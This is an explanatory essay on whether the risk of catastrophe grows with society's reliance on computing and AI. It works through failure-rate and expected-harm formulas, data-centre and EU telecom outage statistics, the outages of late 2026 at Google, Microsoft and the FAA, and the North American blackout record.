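# Does the danger from AI grow with reliance on computing systems, or stay at today's level of failure risk?

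## The question and the quantities it turns on

Over the past few decades, hospitals, banks, power companies and governments have moved much of their work onto computers, and they are now handing part of it to artificial intelligence (AI). When computing systems fail, for minutes or for days, the work that runs on them stops or goes wrong. Researchers and engineers disagree about how growing reliance on these systems affects the chance of a disaster far larger than any outage so far.

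Hospitals run by Island Health, the public health authority on Vancouver Island in Canada, keep their patient records on Cerner, a system owned by the software company Oracle. In the most fully computerized of these hospitals, doctors and nurses also use it to order drugs, lab tests and scans. Island Health announced in *8-Hr Downtime for the Cerner Electronic Health Record* (2024) that the system would move from a data centre in Kamloops, British Columbia, to one hosted by Oracle. Five weeks after the move, the system slowed and froze, and staff worked under outage procedures for two hours. Island Health's *Closing the Loop on the Cerner EHR Service Interruption on March 29* (2024) attributes the failure to human error during a routine system change. Early in 2025 the whole system went down again, this time for more than an hour, and doctors lost access to patient histories and test results.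 Mary-Lyn Fyfe, the authority's chief medical information officer, put unplanned downtime at two to three episodes a year, or about nine hours in all, in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Computer outage disrupts Island Health* (2025).

Some hospital groups also run staff messaging inside the record system. *Networked Behaviors Associated With a Large-Scale Secure Messaging Network* describes 14 hospitals and 282 clinics in Missouri and Illinois that all use one system from the company Epic, which includes a chat program. Chat like this can replace pagers. In *Changes in Communication after Transition from Paging to Collaborative Text Messaging*, trainee emergency doctors went from a median of 42 pages a shift to 107 chat messages. When records, orders and messages all depend on one provider, a single outage can cut off all three.

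On the scaling view, the chance of catastrophe rises with reliance on computing, because more functions stop when a system fails, each failure can reach further, and nobody can reduce the failure rate to zero.

On the constant-risk view, control improves about as fast as reliance grows, so outages and accidents stay roughly the size they are today, even as societies do far more of their work on computers.

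(The capability view rejects the terms of this disagreement, since it ties danger to what AI systems can do and reach, whether or not anyone relies on them.)

Much of the argument between the scaling view and the constant-risk view goes wrong because "risk" and "reliance" can each mean several things. A few definitions and two short formulas can clarify what each side has to show.

### Reliance, failure rate, consequence, control, catastrophe

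Reliance, which some authors call dependence, is the number of society's functions that stop or go wrong if a computing system fails. A function is a job that somebody needs done, such as finding out what a patient is allergic to, clearing a payment, or keeping a water pump running.

An organization can own a system without relying on it, though owning one tends to lead to reliance. According to a government data brief reported in *ONC* (Healthcare Innovation), more than 99 percent of US non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified electronic record system by 2024, while fewer than 10 percent had fully electronic systems in 2008. These figures count installations and don't measure how well a hospital can work without its system. *Computer Crash* (Kilbridge 2003) describes a four-day network failure at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in November 2002. Physicians there had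 placed all inpatient orders by computer since 2001, and many interns at the time had never written an order on paper. The hospital kept running, with staff up to the chief executive carrying records and test results by hand. It had a fallback, another way of doing the job when the system is down, but some of the people who needed it were using it for the first time.

The failure rate is the number of failures per function, or per system, per year. Island Health's record system has a failure rate of two to three a year. The total number of failures also depends on how many systems there are, so it can rise while the rate falls. The failure rate doesn't measure how long failures last. Nine hours of downtime a year is about 0.1% of the time. Most people would accept that from most of their software, but an emergency department may find it hard to accept in the middle of the day.

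Consequence is the harm that one failure does, in deaths, money or user hours lost. It varies greatly between technically similar failures. In April 2025, Oracle engineers doing maintenance deleted storage attached to a key database, and hospitals in the U.S. chain Community Health Systems went back to paper for five days, according to NBC Miami's *Oracle engineers caused dayslong software outage at U.S. hospitals*. The company told Fierce Healthcare that the outage affected 39 hospitals and had "no material impact" on services (*After accidental deletion brought down EHRs, CHS says hospitals' downtime nearly over*).

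In August 2026 JPS, a single hospital in Fort Worth, took its systems offline after noticing suspicious activity. CBS News Texas reported in *JPS outage leaves patients without critical medications* that on the eleventh day patients could not refill essential prescriptions, one woman had lost her surgery date, and the fire department was taking trauma, stroke and heart attack patients elsewhere. The failure that hit 39 hospitals appears to have done less harm than this one, but the comparison may be misleading, because the milder account comes from the company that had the outage, while the JPS account comes from reporters who interviewed patients. Consequence is hard to measure partly because someone has to find out what happened to the people affected.

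Control covers everything that prevents, contains or repairs failures, such as design, testing, redundancy, regulation and trained operators. At Island Health, it includes the checks that the authority said it was working with Oracle to add after the 2024 error. It also includes a read-only copy of the records up to the moment of failure, two "downtime" computers on every hospital unit, and a separate provincial viewer that staff can use if those fail. But a physician who spoke anonymously to Canadian Healthcare Technology said that retrieving information through other systems takes time, and that the main system may be running again by the time staff finish.

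The people who rely on a system often cannot control it. New Zealand's public hospitals had four computer outages in January 2026, and the national health agency attributed three of them to outside vendors, according to RNZ's *Southern hospital IT outage caused by third-party hardware failure, Health NZ says* (2026). Doctors and nurses worked on paper for 36 hours during one of the four outages, on the South Island.

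Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap" as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to constrain them. They concede that neither term has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only a way of organizing questions. Any claim that control "keeps pace" with reliance has the same problem. The solution is to stop treating control as a separate quantity and look for its effects: lower failure rates, smaller consequences, or fewer failures that escalate uncontrollably.

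A catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people or does lasting damage of that order. Every outage described above falls so far short of this that it may not belong on the same scale. If half a country's hospitals had to work on paper for a week, that would be a severe outage but very probably not a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki set the threshold higher, at extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They likewise insist that evidence that a technology can cause severe disruption is weaker than evidence that it can cause one of those outcomes.

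### Expected harm

Three of these quantities multiply to give expected harm, the harm that failures do in an average year:

H = N × r × C

N is the number of functions relied on, r is the number of failures per function per year, and C is the average harm per failure. As an example, we can count Island Health's record system as one function and assume an invented figure of 1,000 clinicians shut out by each outage. Nine hours of downtime over 2.5 outages a year averages 3.6 hours per outage, so C is 3,600 user hours. H is then N × r × C = 1 × 2.5 × 3,600 = 9,000 user hours a year.

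Since H is a product, the growth rates of its parts add up:

growth of H = growth of N + growth of r + growth of C

(This is exact for continuous growth rates and close enough for small yearly percentages.) Expected harm therefore stays constant only if the three growth rates sum to zero. If reliance grows, the failure rate or the average consequence must shrink at a matching rate. The constant-risk view thus requires control to keep improving for as long as reliance grows, not just to be good.

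How much better depends on what happens to consequence along the way. A simple assumption is that the average harm per failure grows with reliance as N to the power g:

C ∝ N^g

If g is zero, a failure does the same harm however much else runs on computers. There are reasons to expect g to be above zero. A hospital that loses its ordering system while its pagers still work is only inconvenienced, because a nurse can page a doctor and take the order verbally. If messages run on the same system as orders and that system fails, the nurse has to go and find the doctor. Losing each function then does more harm, because its usual substitute is lost too. The security specialist Dan Geer asserts this generally in *Resolved*, where he writes that each new dependence "raises the magnitude of downside risk". But g could also be negative. A large provider can afford engineers on call around the clock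 and may restore service faster than a hospital's own small team, in which case the average failure does less harm as more customers join.

Putting the assumption into the formula gives H ∝ N^(1+g) × r, so to hold H steady, the failure rate r must change in proportion to N^−(1+g). If reliance doubles, the failure rate must fall to 2^−(1+g) times its old level. That is half with g = 0, about 35 percent with g = 0.5, a quarter with g = 1, and about 71 percent with g = −0.5.

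These differences compound. After three doublings of reliance, the failure rate has to fall to 12.5 percent of its starting value if g = 0, and to 4.4 percent if g = 0.5. If each doubling takes ten years, that requires a continuous decline of about 7 percent a year in the first case and a little over 10 percent in the second, for thirty years. These rates are not absurd in engineering, but they have to be sustained across the functions where the harm occurs, which may not be the easiest to improve.

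Kilbridge concluded from the Boston crash that as hospitals depend more on information technology, their responsibility to protect their systems "increases proportionately". If protection rose in exact proportion to reliance, the failure rate would halve when reliance doubled, which is the case g = 0. That would be too little protection if failures also became more harmful. Kilbridge was describing a duty, which he said hospitals would find difficult and costly to meet, so his statement is not evidence that they have met it.

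### Four meanings of "constant"

People who say that risk stays constant may be talking about any of four quantities.

They may mean the failure rate per system, which an engineer responsible for one data centre or hospital naturally watches. This rate does not account for how many other systems there are.

They may mean the number of failures a year across society, N × r, which is closer to what a newspaper reader notices. This number can rise while the rate falls. Uptime Intelligence's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) describes a rising number of data centre outages but a steady decline in outages per data centre.

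People who ask whether the danger grows may mean expected harm, which depends partly on how severe the consequences are. Or they may mean the yearly probability of a catastrophe, to which the number of ordinary failures is only indirectly relevant.

The table uses invented values to show all four quantities before and after reliance doubles. It starts with 1,000 functions and an average harm of $1 million per failure. With g = 0.5, the doubling raises that average to about $1.41 million. Expected harm here covers only ordinary failures, and q is the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe. For simplicity, every failure counts as serious and is independent of the others.

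| | Failures per function per year | Failures a year | Expected harm a year | q | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 functions, at the start | 0.02 | 20 | $20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 functions, failure rate unchanged | 0.02 | 40 | $57 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 functions, failure rate halved | 0.01 | 20 | $28 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 functions, failure rate cut to 35% | 0.007 | 14 | $20 million | 3 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

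If each system's failure rate stays the same, society has twice as many failures and nearly three times the harm. Halving the rate brings failures back to 20 a year, but harm is still up by two fifths because each failure costs more. Only cutting the rate to 35 percent of its original level holds expected harm at $20 million. In that case, a yearly review would look very good, with systems almost three times as reliable, fewer outages and no more damage than before. But the chance of catastrophe would have doubled because q has tripled, and none of the other columns would show it.

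A society could also have more outages each year, and more harm from them, while its chance of catastrophe fell because it had become much better at stopping failures from spreading. The trend in outages therefore doesn't prove either the scaling view or the constant-risk view.

### The yearly probability of catastrophe

The last column of the table comes from a second formula. Let F be the number of serious failures a year and q the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. If failures occur independently of one another, catastrophes arrive at an average rate of F × q a year, and the probability of a year without any is exp(−F × q). The probability of at least one is then

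P = 1 − exp(−F × q)

With F = 20 and q = 1 in 10,000, F × q is 0.002 and P is about 0.2 percent a year. Over a century the exponent is a hundred times larger, 0.2, and the probability is about 18 percent. Both inputs are made up, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of any real risk. The example shows that a constant risk need not be small, because a yearly chance that looks negligible adds up over a few generations. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly remark that their gap between capability and control might stay unchanged and still describe an unsafe arrangement.

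F counts events, and one event can take down many functions. In July 2024 a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security program crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports downtime during that outage at internet addresses belonging to 759 US hospitals. This counts as hundreds of function failures when estimating expected harm, but as one serious failure when estimating the probability of catastrophe, though perhaps one with a higher q than most. The formula also treats q as a single number, but a fault in a power grid is far more likely to end in mass death than a fault in a clinic's booking page. An average over all serious failures hides that difference, and a few unusual failures may account for nearly all of the average.

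Rare events of this size also make the earlier formula hard to apply. Suppose a catastrophe kills a million people. At 0.2 percent a year, catastrophes add 2,000 deaths a year to expected harm, although in 998 years out of 1,000 they kill no one. An average consequence calculated from the past twenty years of outages would almost certainly miss those deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. A Hoover Institution essay on correlated risk in computer networks quotes the point that the extremes almost entirely determine the average, so anyone unsure about the extremes is also unsure about the average.

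People can count F, at least roughly, for some kinds of system, but no one can count q. A disruption has to pass through several stages before it kills a million people. Sienicki and Sienicki set out an illustrative sequence for AI: a hazardous process has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilization-scale catastrophe follows. They require separate evidence for each step and decline to put numbers on any of them.

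Invented numbers can still show how q behaves. If each of the four steps has a one in ten chance of happening once the previous step has happened, q is 0.1 to the fourth power, or 1 in 10,000, the value used above. Suppose greater reliance doubles each chance to one in five, because fewer fallbacks remain and more functions share a supplier. Each step is still unlikely, but q is sixteen times higher. With 20 serious failures a year, the chance of catastrophe is then about 3 percent a year, which is close to certainty over a century. If better containment and quicker repair instead halve each of the original chances, q falls to a sixteenth of its original value, and the risk is a little over 1 percent a century. Modest changes to every step, if they are all in the same direction, therefore affect the risk far more than any likely change in the number of failures.

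For this reason the dispute is largely about whether q changes. A defender of the scaling view can grant that systems grow more reliable every year and still argue that reliance raises q faster than engineering lowers F. A defender of the constant-risk view has to hold that, as computers take on more work, q stays constant, falls, or rises no faster than F falls. Two people could agree on every outage statistic, put F at 20, and still disagree widely about the risk. The chance of catastrophe over a century is about 2 percent if q is 1 in 100,000 and about 86 percent if q is 1 in 1,000.

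## How often computing systems and infrastructure fail today

The last example used an invented figure of 20 serious failures a year. Several organizations publish real counts, but nobody keeps one for computing as a whole. An industry institute surveys the people who run data centres and collects press reports of outages. A European agency gathers incident reports from telecom regulators. Private companies read the web pages on which cloud providers announce their own faults. Each count covers different systems and has its own threshold for what is bad enough to record, so adding the totals together would be meaningless. (Power cuts and AI incidents have separate records again.)

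### Outages at data centres

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asks operators every year whether their organization has had an impactful outage in the past three years. The share who said yes fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026).

Operators who had an outage also rate their worst one from 1 to 5. A 4 is "serious", with some financial losses and possibly safety concerns, and a 5 is "severe", with large losses and major damage to services. In 2025, 10 percent of these operators chose 4 or 5, so about one in 20 of all operators surveyed had a serious or severe outage in three years. In 2024, 53 percent had an outage and 9 percent of those chose 4 or 5, which gives almost the same share. Outages overall became a little rarer between the two surveys, but serious ones apparently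 did not. However, 5 percent of the 754 operators who answered in 2025 is only about 38 organizations, so a few more or fewer would change the comparison.

Uptime also collects outages reported in the news, on social media or in company statements. It found 27 in 2016, 165 in 2019, and between 109 and 122 in every year since, with 122 in 2025. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of this kind of source as "poor", compared with "fair/good" for the surveys. The list misses outages that no journalist notices, so it over-represents large consumer services and countries with an open press. Uptime also leaves out failures with negligible effects and security breaches that don't interrupt a service. Neither source focuses yet on the very large data centres that companies have recently built for training AI, because most have only just started running.

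Based on press reports, Donnellan and colleagues expect 10 to 20 outages a year worldwide that cause serious or severe losses, though elsewhere in the same report they put the usual number at 15 to 20. Their breakdown for 2025 suggests about 41, since they class 27 percent of the 122 outages as serious and 7 percent as severe. The lower figures may describe a typical year over a longer period, or only the most prominent cases. Either way, the invented value of 20 was about right for outages that reach the press, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

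The surveys also cover causes and costs. Power problems caused 45 percent of operators' most recent impactful outages in 2025, down from 54 percent a year earlier, although only 96 operators answered that question. In a separate Uptime survey in early 2026, 92 percent of respondents said human error had contributed to their significant outages, at least in a minor way. Fifty-seven percent of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the rising costs mainly to the growing number of businesses that depend on a single data centre or cluster of data centres, so in the terms used above, they think C is growing with N.

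### Turning the survey into a yearly rate

A share of operators over three years is not a failure rate, but it implies one if outages arrive independently and every operator faces the same risk. The chance that an operator with r outages a year has at least one in three years is

S = 1 − exp(−3r)

and solving for r gives

r = −ln(1 − S) / 3

| Survey year | Operators with an outage in three years | Implied outages per operator per year |
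|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 69% | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 60% | 0.31 |
| 2023 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 53% | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 50% | 0.23 |

The implied outage rate roughly halved in five years, a fall of about 12 percent a year. The total number of outages is this rate times the number of data centres in operation. With the rate falling this fast, the total rises only if the number of data centres grows by more than about 14 percent a year (1 / 0.876 ≈ 1.14).

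Most of the improvement came early. Between 2023 and 2025 the implied rate fell by only about 7 percent a year, so growth of a little over 7 percent a year would have raised the total. With samples of this size, chance could explain the three-point drop from 2024 to 2025, but not the 24-point drop since 2020.

In the section 1 examples, where reliance doubles every ten years, the failure rate had to fall by about 7 percent a year, or by a little over 10 percent if failures also became more harmful. The five-year average decline meets both requirements, but the decline over the past two years only just meets the 7 percent one.

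The calculated rates are too low because they treat all operators as alike, when some have far more outages than others. Suppose half of all operators never have an outage and the other half have five a year. The survey would still show 50 percent, but the average rate would be 2.5 a year instead of 0.23. A falling share would then still be good news, but it would mean that more operators were avoiding outages entirely, rather than that outages were becoming less frequent for every operator.

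The survey also covers whole organizations, many of which run several sites. If the average operator has added sites since 2020, the rate per site has fallen faster than the figures in the table. Different people answer each year, and they have to remember three years back and decide for themselves what "impactful" means. Consecutive surveys share two of their three years, so a sudden change in reliability would take three years to show fully.

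The growth of the estate is harder to establish. Donnellan and colleagues say outages are becoming rarer relative to the growth of IT, but they give no figure for that growth. The rising total and falling rate mentioned in section 1 come from Uptime Intelligence, the institute's research arm, which reports the same fall per megawatt of capacity. If the total is rising and the survey rates are a fair guide, the estate must have grown by more than 14 percent a year since 2020. But this estimate assumes Uptime's claim about totals is correct, so it can't be used to check that claim.

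Counts of outages reported in the press don't show whether failures are becoming rarer relative to the amount of infrastructure. The counts rose from 118 in 2020 to 122 in 2025, less than 1 percent a year. That would be consistent with a falling failure rate if infrastructure grew by about 15 percent a year, but also with a fixed number of journalists having room for a fixed number of outage stories. The answer also depends on whether infrastructure is measured in megawatts or buildings, because megawatts grow faster when new sites are larger than old ones.

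None of these units measures reliance. A hospital that moves its records into an existing data centre makes more functions depend on computing without adding a building, and perhaps with hardly any extra power. The survey therefore supports the claim that data centre operators have become better at avoiding outages, but it is much weaker evidence that they have improved as fast as society's reliance on them has grown.

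Donnellan and colleagues are cautious about the recent plateau. They suspect that better practice is still reducing outages, but that more complex systems, strained power grids and the power demands of AI hardware are offsetting much of the gain.

### Telecom networks in the European Union

European telecom operators must report major incidents to their national regulators, who send yearly summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because reporting is compulsory, this record depends less on press coverage. It also measures harm in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

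The regulators reported 188 incidents in 2024, up from 156 the year before and the most since the series began in 2012. But the user hours lost fell by more than half, from 3,906 million to 1,743 million (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*). The 2024 loss averages a little under four hours for each of the roughly 450 million people who live in the EU.

| Cause, 2024 | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) |
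|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 |

Naydenov and colleagues conclude that telecom networks are probably becoming more resilient. There is reason to doubt this, because the large drop in lost user hours from 2023 to 2024 is largely due to how badly software updates went wrong in 2023. Faulty software changes and updates accounted for 2,731 million lost user hours that year, or 70 percent of the total, and only about 520 million in 2024. Without them, the loss was almost the same in both years, at about 1,175 million hours in 2023 and 1,220 million in 2024. The subtraction is rough, since one incident can have several causes.

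Losses from natural phenomena such as storms and floods, by contrast, rose from 72 million to 605 million user hours in 2024, with eight incidents involving floods accounting for more than half of the 2024 figure. Because a few very large incidents can dominate a year's total, a longer comparison is more informative. User hours lost in 2024 were about the same as ten years earlier, while the number of reported incidents had risen considerably.

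The rise in incidents is uncertain because most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, so operators now report incidents they would once have kept to themselves. The series also began to include internet-based services such as WhatsApp and Skype around 2021, when they came under the rules. Lower thresholds can explain why minor incidents rose from 26 to 44 between 2023 and 2024, but they can't easily explain why very large ones rose from 77 to 92.

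The telecom series does not continue directly into 2025, because the NIS2 directive, a broader EU law, replaced its legal basis in October 2024. ENISA now publishes incidents from many sectors together, including energy, banking and health. Its online database lists 500 incidents of minor impact in 2024, 530 in 2025 and 170 in the first quarter of 2026. These numbers cover only the mildest category across all sectors, so they are not comparable with the telecom series' figure of 188.

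The database also needs careful handling. It lists 34 minor incidents in 2019 with a combined duration of 8.3 million hours, or about 950 years, which is presumably a data-entry error.

### The outages of October and November 2026

Four large failures disrupted banking, email and air travel within four weeks in late 2026. They show details that the yearly counts leave out, such as how a fault spreads and what people do until service returns.

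On the night of 19 October, a power disruption hit a Google data centre in London. Batteries took over as designed. According to Google's incident report, which Financial Express summarized, a fault in the controller that starts the emergency generators then kept them from taking over, and the building lost power when the batteries ran down. The outage affected 38 Google services and lasted about six hours, although some customers' virtual machines took longer to recover. *The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026) reports that customers of the banking app Revolut had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe, and that British courts had trouble with their video systems. Google says the electrical failure was limited to one of the zones into which it divides its London facilities.

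Microsoft's failure on 12 November was much larger. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the meeting program Teams, has more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions. Microsoft reported that the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 UTC the next day and that most affected users could not open their mailboxes.

The cause was a defective fix that Microsoft had installed in July on the gateway servers that pass traffic to these services. Under certain loads, the defect made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and stopped responding. This did not happen for more than three months. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* that load tests had missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer ones.

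As a routine safety measure, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also carried email about 15 hours before the outage. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. When North American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze, and the system redirected their traffic to working servers, which then froze too. More than 80 percent of the gateway servers in North America stopped responding, according to the final report as described in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have kept the problem within one part of the network.

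Repairs were slow because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, and because servers that came back online froze again under the waiting traffic, as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it and restart it again before returning it to use.

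Some British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people to call instead. Pharmacists in the UK warned that prescriptions might be late, and hospitals in Canada lost access to email. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million. But for many users the harm was a day's delay. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, and Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost.

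On 13 November, while Microsoft was still restoring email, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecom network, was installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, after an attempt in October had failed. According to the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, the main fibre-optic line had an undetected fault, and the technician went ahead despite configuration problems. The router then flooded the network over a backup line.

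In MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA explained that older equipment became unstable as it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

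Airlines cancelled about 12,460 flights that day, though the FAA says the ground stop did not cause all of them. US transportation secretary Sean Duffy later cited more than 18,000 cancellations and 1.5 million affected passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026).

In early December, L3Harris and Duffy still disagreed about the cause. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre. Duffy called it the "vendor's error" and told senators that the router was sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The router maker Cisco found in a review that the two types can work together if the installer integrates them properly, and that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by being slow to detect the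 problem, as The Wall Street Journal reported in *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris had already installed 68 devices of the same model without this problem, so incompatibility alone is probably not the full explanation. Duffy has asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

The fourth failure happened on 16 November, when a software bug in hardware at the US bank JPMorgan Chase disrupted online banking and delayed transactions. Customers of other banks also reported delays, including in payments through the transfer service Zelle, whose operator said its own network was running. Chase ruled out a cyberattack and later said transactions were posting normally. Business Today reported that on the same day United Airlines had a fault in programs that give pilots information such as aircraft weight, and some flights left late.

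The nationwide ground stop in November was only the third in 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). One of the three followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other two were caused by technical failures. Schaper's *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* (2023) reports that in the January 2023 failure, contract staff accidentally deleted files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots, and the FAA held departures for about 90 minutes.

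Two events in 25 years is an average of one every twelve or thirteen years, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one a century to one every three or four years. Both happened within the last four years, which may mean the risk has risen, or may mean very little. Regional failures are more common. In September 2025, flights stopped for about five hours at Dallas's two main airports after cuts to both the main and the backup cable. The FAA said that L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

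### Whether the cluster needs a common explanation

Three of these failures happened within five days, and many people looked for a shared cause. No investigator has reported a link, and the known causes have little in common: a generator controller in London, a defect in Microsoft's gateway software, a badly installed router in Arkansas and a bug in a bank's own hardware. CityNews described the failures as separate and their timing as coincidental, and The Wall Street Journal called them unrelated.

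Independent events bunch together more often than most people expect, and a count of cloud outages shows how much. The company Control Plane keeps a tracker of major outages at four providers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. It recorded 18 between the start of January and 10 November 2026, according to Financial Express, or about 0.4 a week. If outages arrive independently at that rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and

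P(3 or more) = 1 − exp(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) ≈ 0.8%

Any particular week is therefore unlikely to have three or more, but the chance that at least one of the 52 calendar weeks in a year does is about one in three. People notice clusters in any seven days in a row, not just in calendar weeks, and the chance that a year includes a seven-day stretch with three or more is about 60 percent.

This probability covers only failures in the tracker, which include just one of the four described above, the one in London, so it isn't the probability of what happened in November. The FAA's network and JPMorgan's hardware don't belong to any of the tracker's four providers. Microsoft 365 is a different product from Azure, and the count stops two days before Microsoft's outage. The probability for November would have to count every failure anywhere that would have seemed part of the same wave. Nobody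 has a list of those, but Uptime's figures give a range.

| Outages a year | Basis | Three or more in a given week | In at least one week of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Low end of what Donnellan and colleagues expect | 0.1% | 5% |
| 21 | Control Plane's rate for 2026 | 0.8% | 34% |
| 41 | Serious and severe outages in 2025, from the shares in Donnellan and colleagues | 4.5% | 91% |
| 122 | All press-reported outages in 2025 | 41% | Almost certain |

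A week like the one in November is surprising if only ten outages a year are bad enough to count, but if 41 are, a year without such a week would be unusual. The result depends most on the threshold for counting an outage, and people tend to lower that threshold once a cluster has begun. A fault in United's pilot software became part of a national story after two days of headlines about email and grounded flights. In a quiet month, it might have been a paragraph in the business pages.

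Major cloud outages have come in clusters before. AWS, Azure and Cloudflare all had major outages between 20 October and 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare had another on 5 December (IncidentHub, *Major Cloud Outages of 2025*). In 2023, Google Cloud, AWS and Azure each had a large regional failure in close succession (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Three cloud providers three outages*).

So chance is enough to explain the timing. It may not explain all of it, since a test on three or four events would miss a moderate tendency for outages to occur together. Such a tendency might arise, for instance, if companies do more maintenance in some months than in others.

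The failures seem to share a weakness in the backups. In London the generators didn't start. At Microsoft the automatic transfer of traffic, which is meant to keep services running, spread the overload from server to server. At the FAA the flood travelled over a backup line. This weakness helps explain why each outage became so large, though not why they all came in the same month. It is more relevant to the consequences of a failure than to the failure rate.

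### Why the tracker's rise is weak evidence of a trend

Control Plane's tracker has 62 entries since January 2020. Of these, 44 are from the six years before 2026, or about seven a year, and 18 are from 2026, a yearly rate of about 21. If the true rate had been constant, the chance of so large a jump would be less than one in a thousand, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain it. The rise could still come from the way Control Plane collects its entries.

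Recent outages are easier to find for a list like this than old ones, because the providers' notices are still online and people remember them. A major outage in 2020 that nobody wrote up in detail may be missing. The providers have also opened new regions since then, which leads to more outages even if each region is as reliable as before. Two of the 18 entries are AWS regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that, according to the tracker, drone strikes damaged in March. They count as two outages although they belong to a single conflict, and they are not evidence about whether engineers have become worse at running data centres.

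Counts from other trackers depend heavily on how an outage is defined. IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* counts an outage whenever a provider updates its public status page to show degraded performance or a minor or major issue. In figures from Outage Roundup (2026) that include minor outages, Cloudflare had 812 in twelve months and Azure had 31. Cloudflare probably reports small faults that Azure does not, since it is unlikely to be 26 times less reliable. A provider that became more open about its faults would therefore appear to be getting worse. TechnologyChecker's *Internet Outage Tracker Q3 2026* lists 22 internet disruptions in the second quarter of 2026 and 49 in the third, but 18 of the 49 were shutdowns that Iraq ordered during school exams.

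The Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that overall availability at the large cloud providers improved in 2025, the last full year before the tracker's jump, but that the worst cases got worse. A count of major outages can't separate those two changes. To show that clouds are failing more often, Control Plane would have to count outages under the same definition for every year since 2020 and divide each year's count by the number of regions in service.

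## What ordinary failures can and cannot say about catastrophes

No computing failure has killed a million people, so we cannot estimate q, the chance that a serious failure becomes a catastrophe, by counting cases. A less direct method is to measure how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger, then extrapolate to sizes that have not occurred yet. This requires decades of records, covering failures of very different sizes and reported under similar rules. Computing has no such records, but the North American power grid does, and several research groups have studied them since 2000.

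### The North American blackout record

US utilities must report any disturbance that cuts off more than 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts (MW) of demand. A customer is a household or business with an electricity account, so 50,000 customers usually means more than 100,000 people. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) starts from 933 reports to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, covering 1984 to 2006.

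The researchers merged reports of the same event (the blackout of 14 August 2003 had six), which left 856 events. They then dropped 102 cases in which utilities had only lowered the voltage or asked people to use less electricity, and 207 with no recorded size. Some of the remaining 547 blackouts had a size in megawatts but not in customers, or the reverse, so they estimated the missing figure at about 300 customers per megawatt. They also scaled every blackout to the population and electricity demand of the year 2000, so that a 300 MW blackout in 1984 counts as 498 MW. In the adjusted data, 373 blackouts affected at least 50,000 customers.

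Hines and colleagues tested whether better monitoring and control equipment had made large blackouts rarer. The median number of blackouts affecting more than 50,000 customers rose from 11 a year in 1984–1995 to 23 a year in 1996–2006. Utilities may have begun to report more of the smaller storm outages, so the researchers also looked only at blackouts of at least 300 MW that were not caused by hurricanes, ice storms, earthquakes or tornadoes. The median still rose, from 9 to 13 a year, but the rise was statistically significant in only one of their two tests. They concluded that large blackouts had not become rarer, but did not claim that they had become more common.

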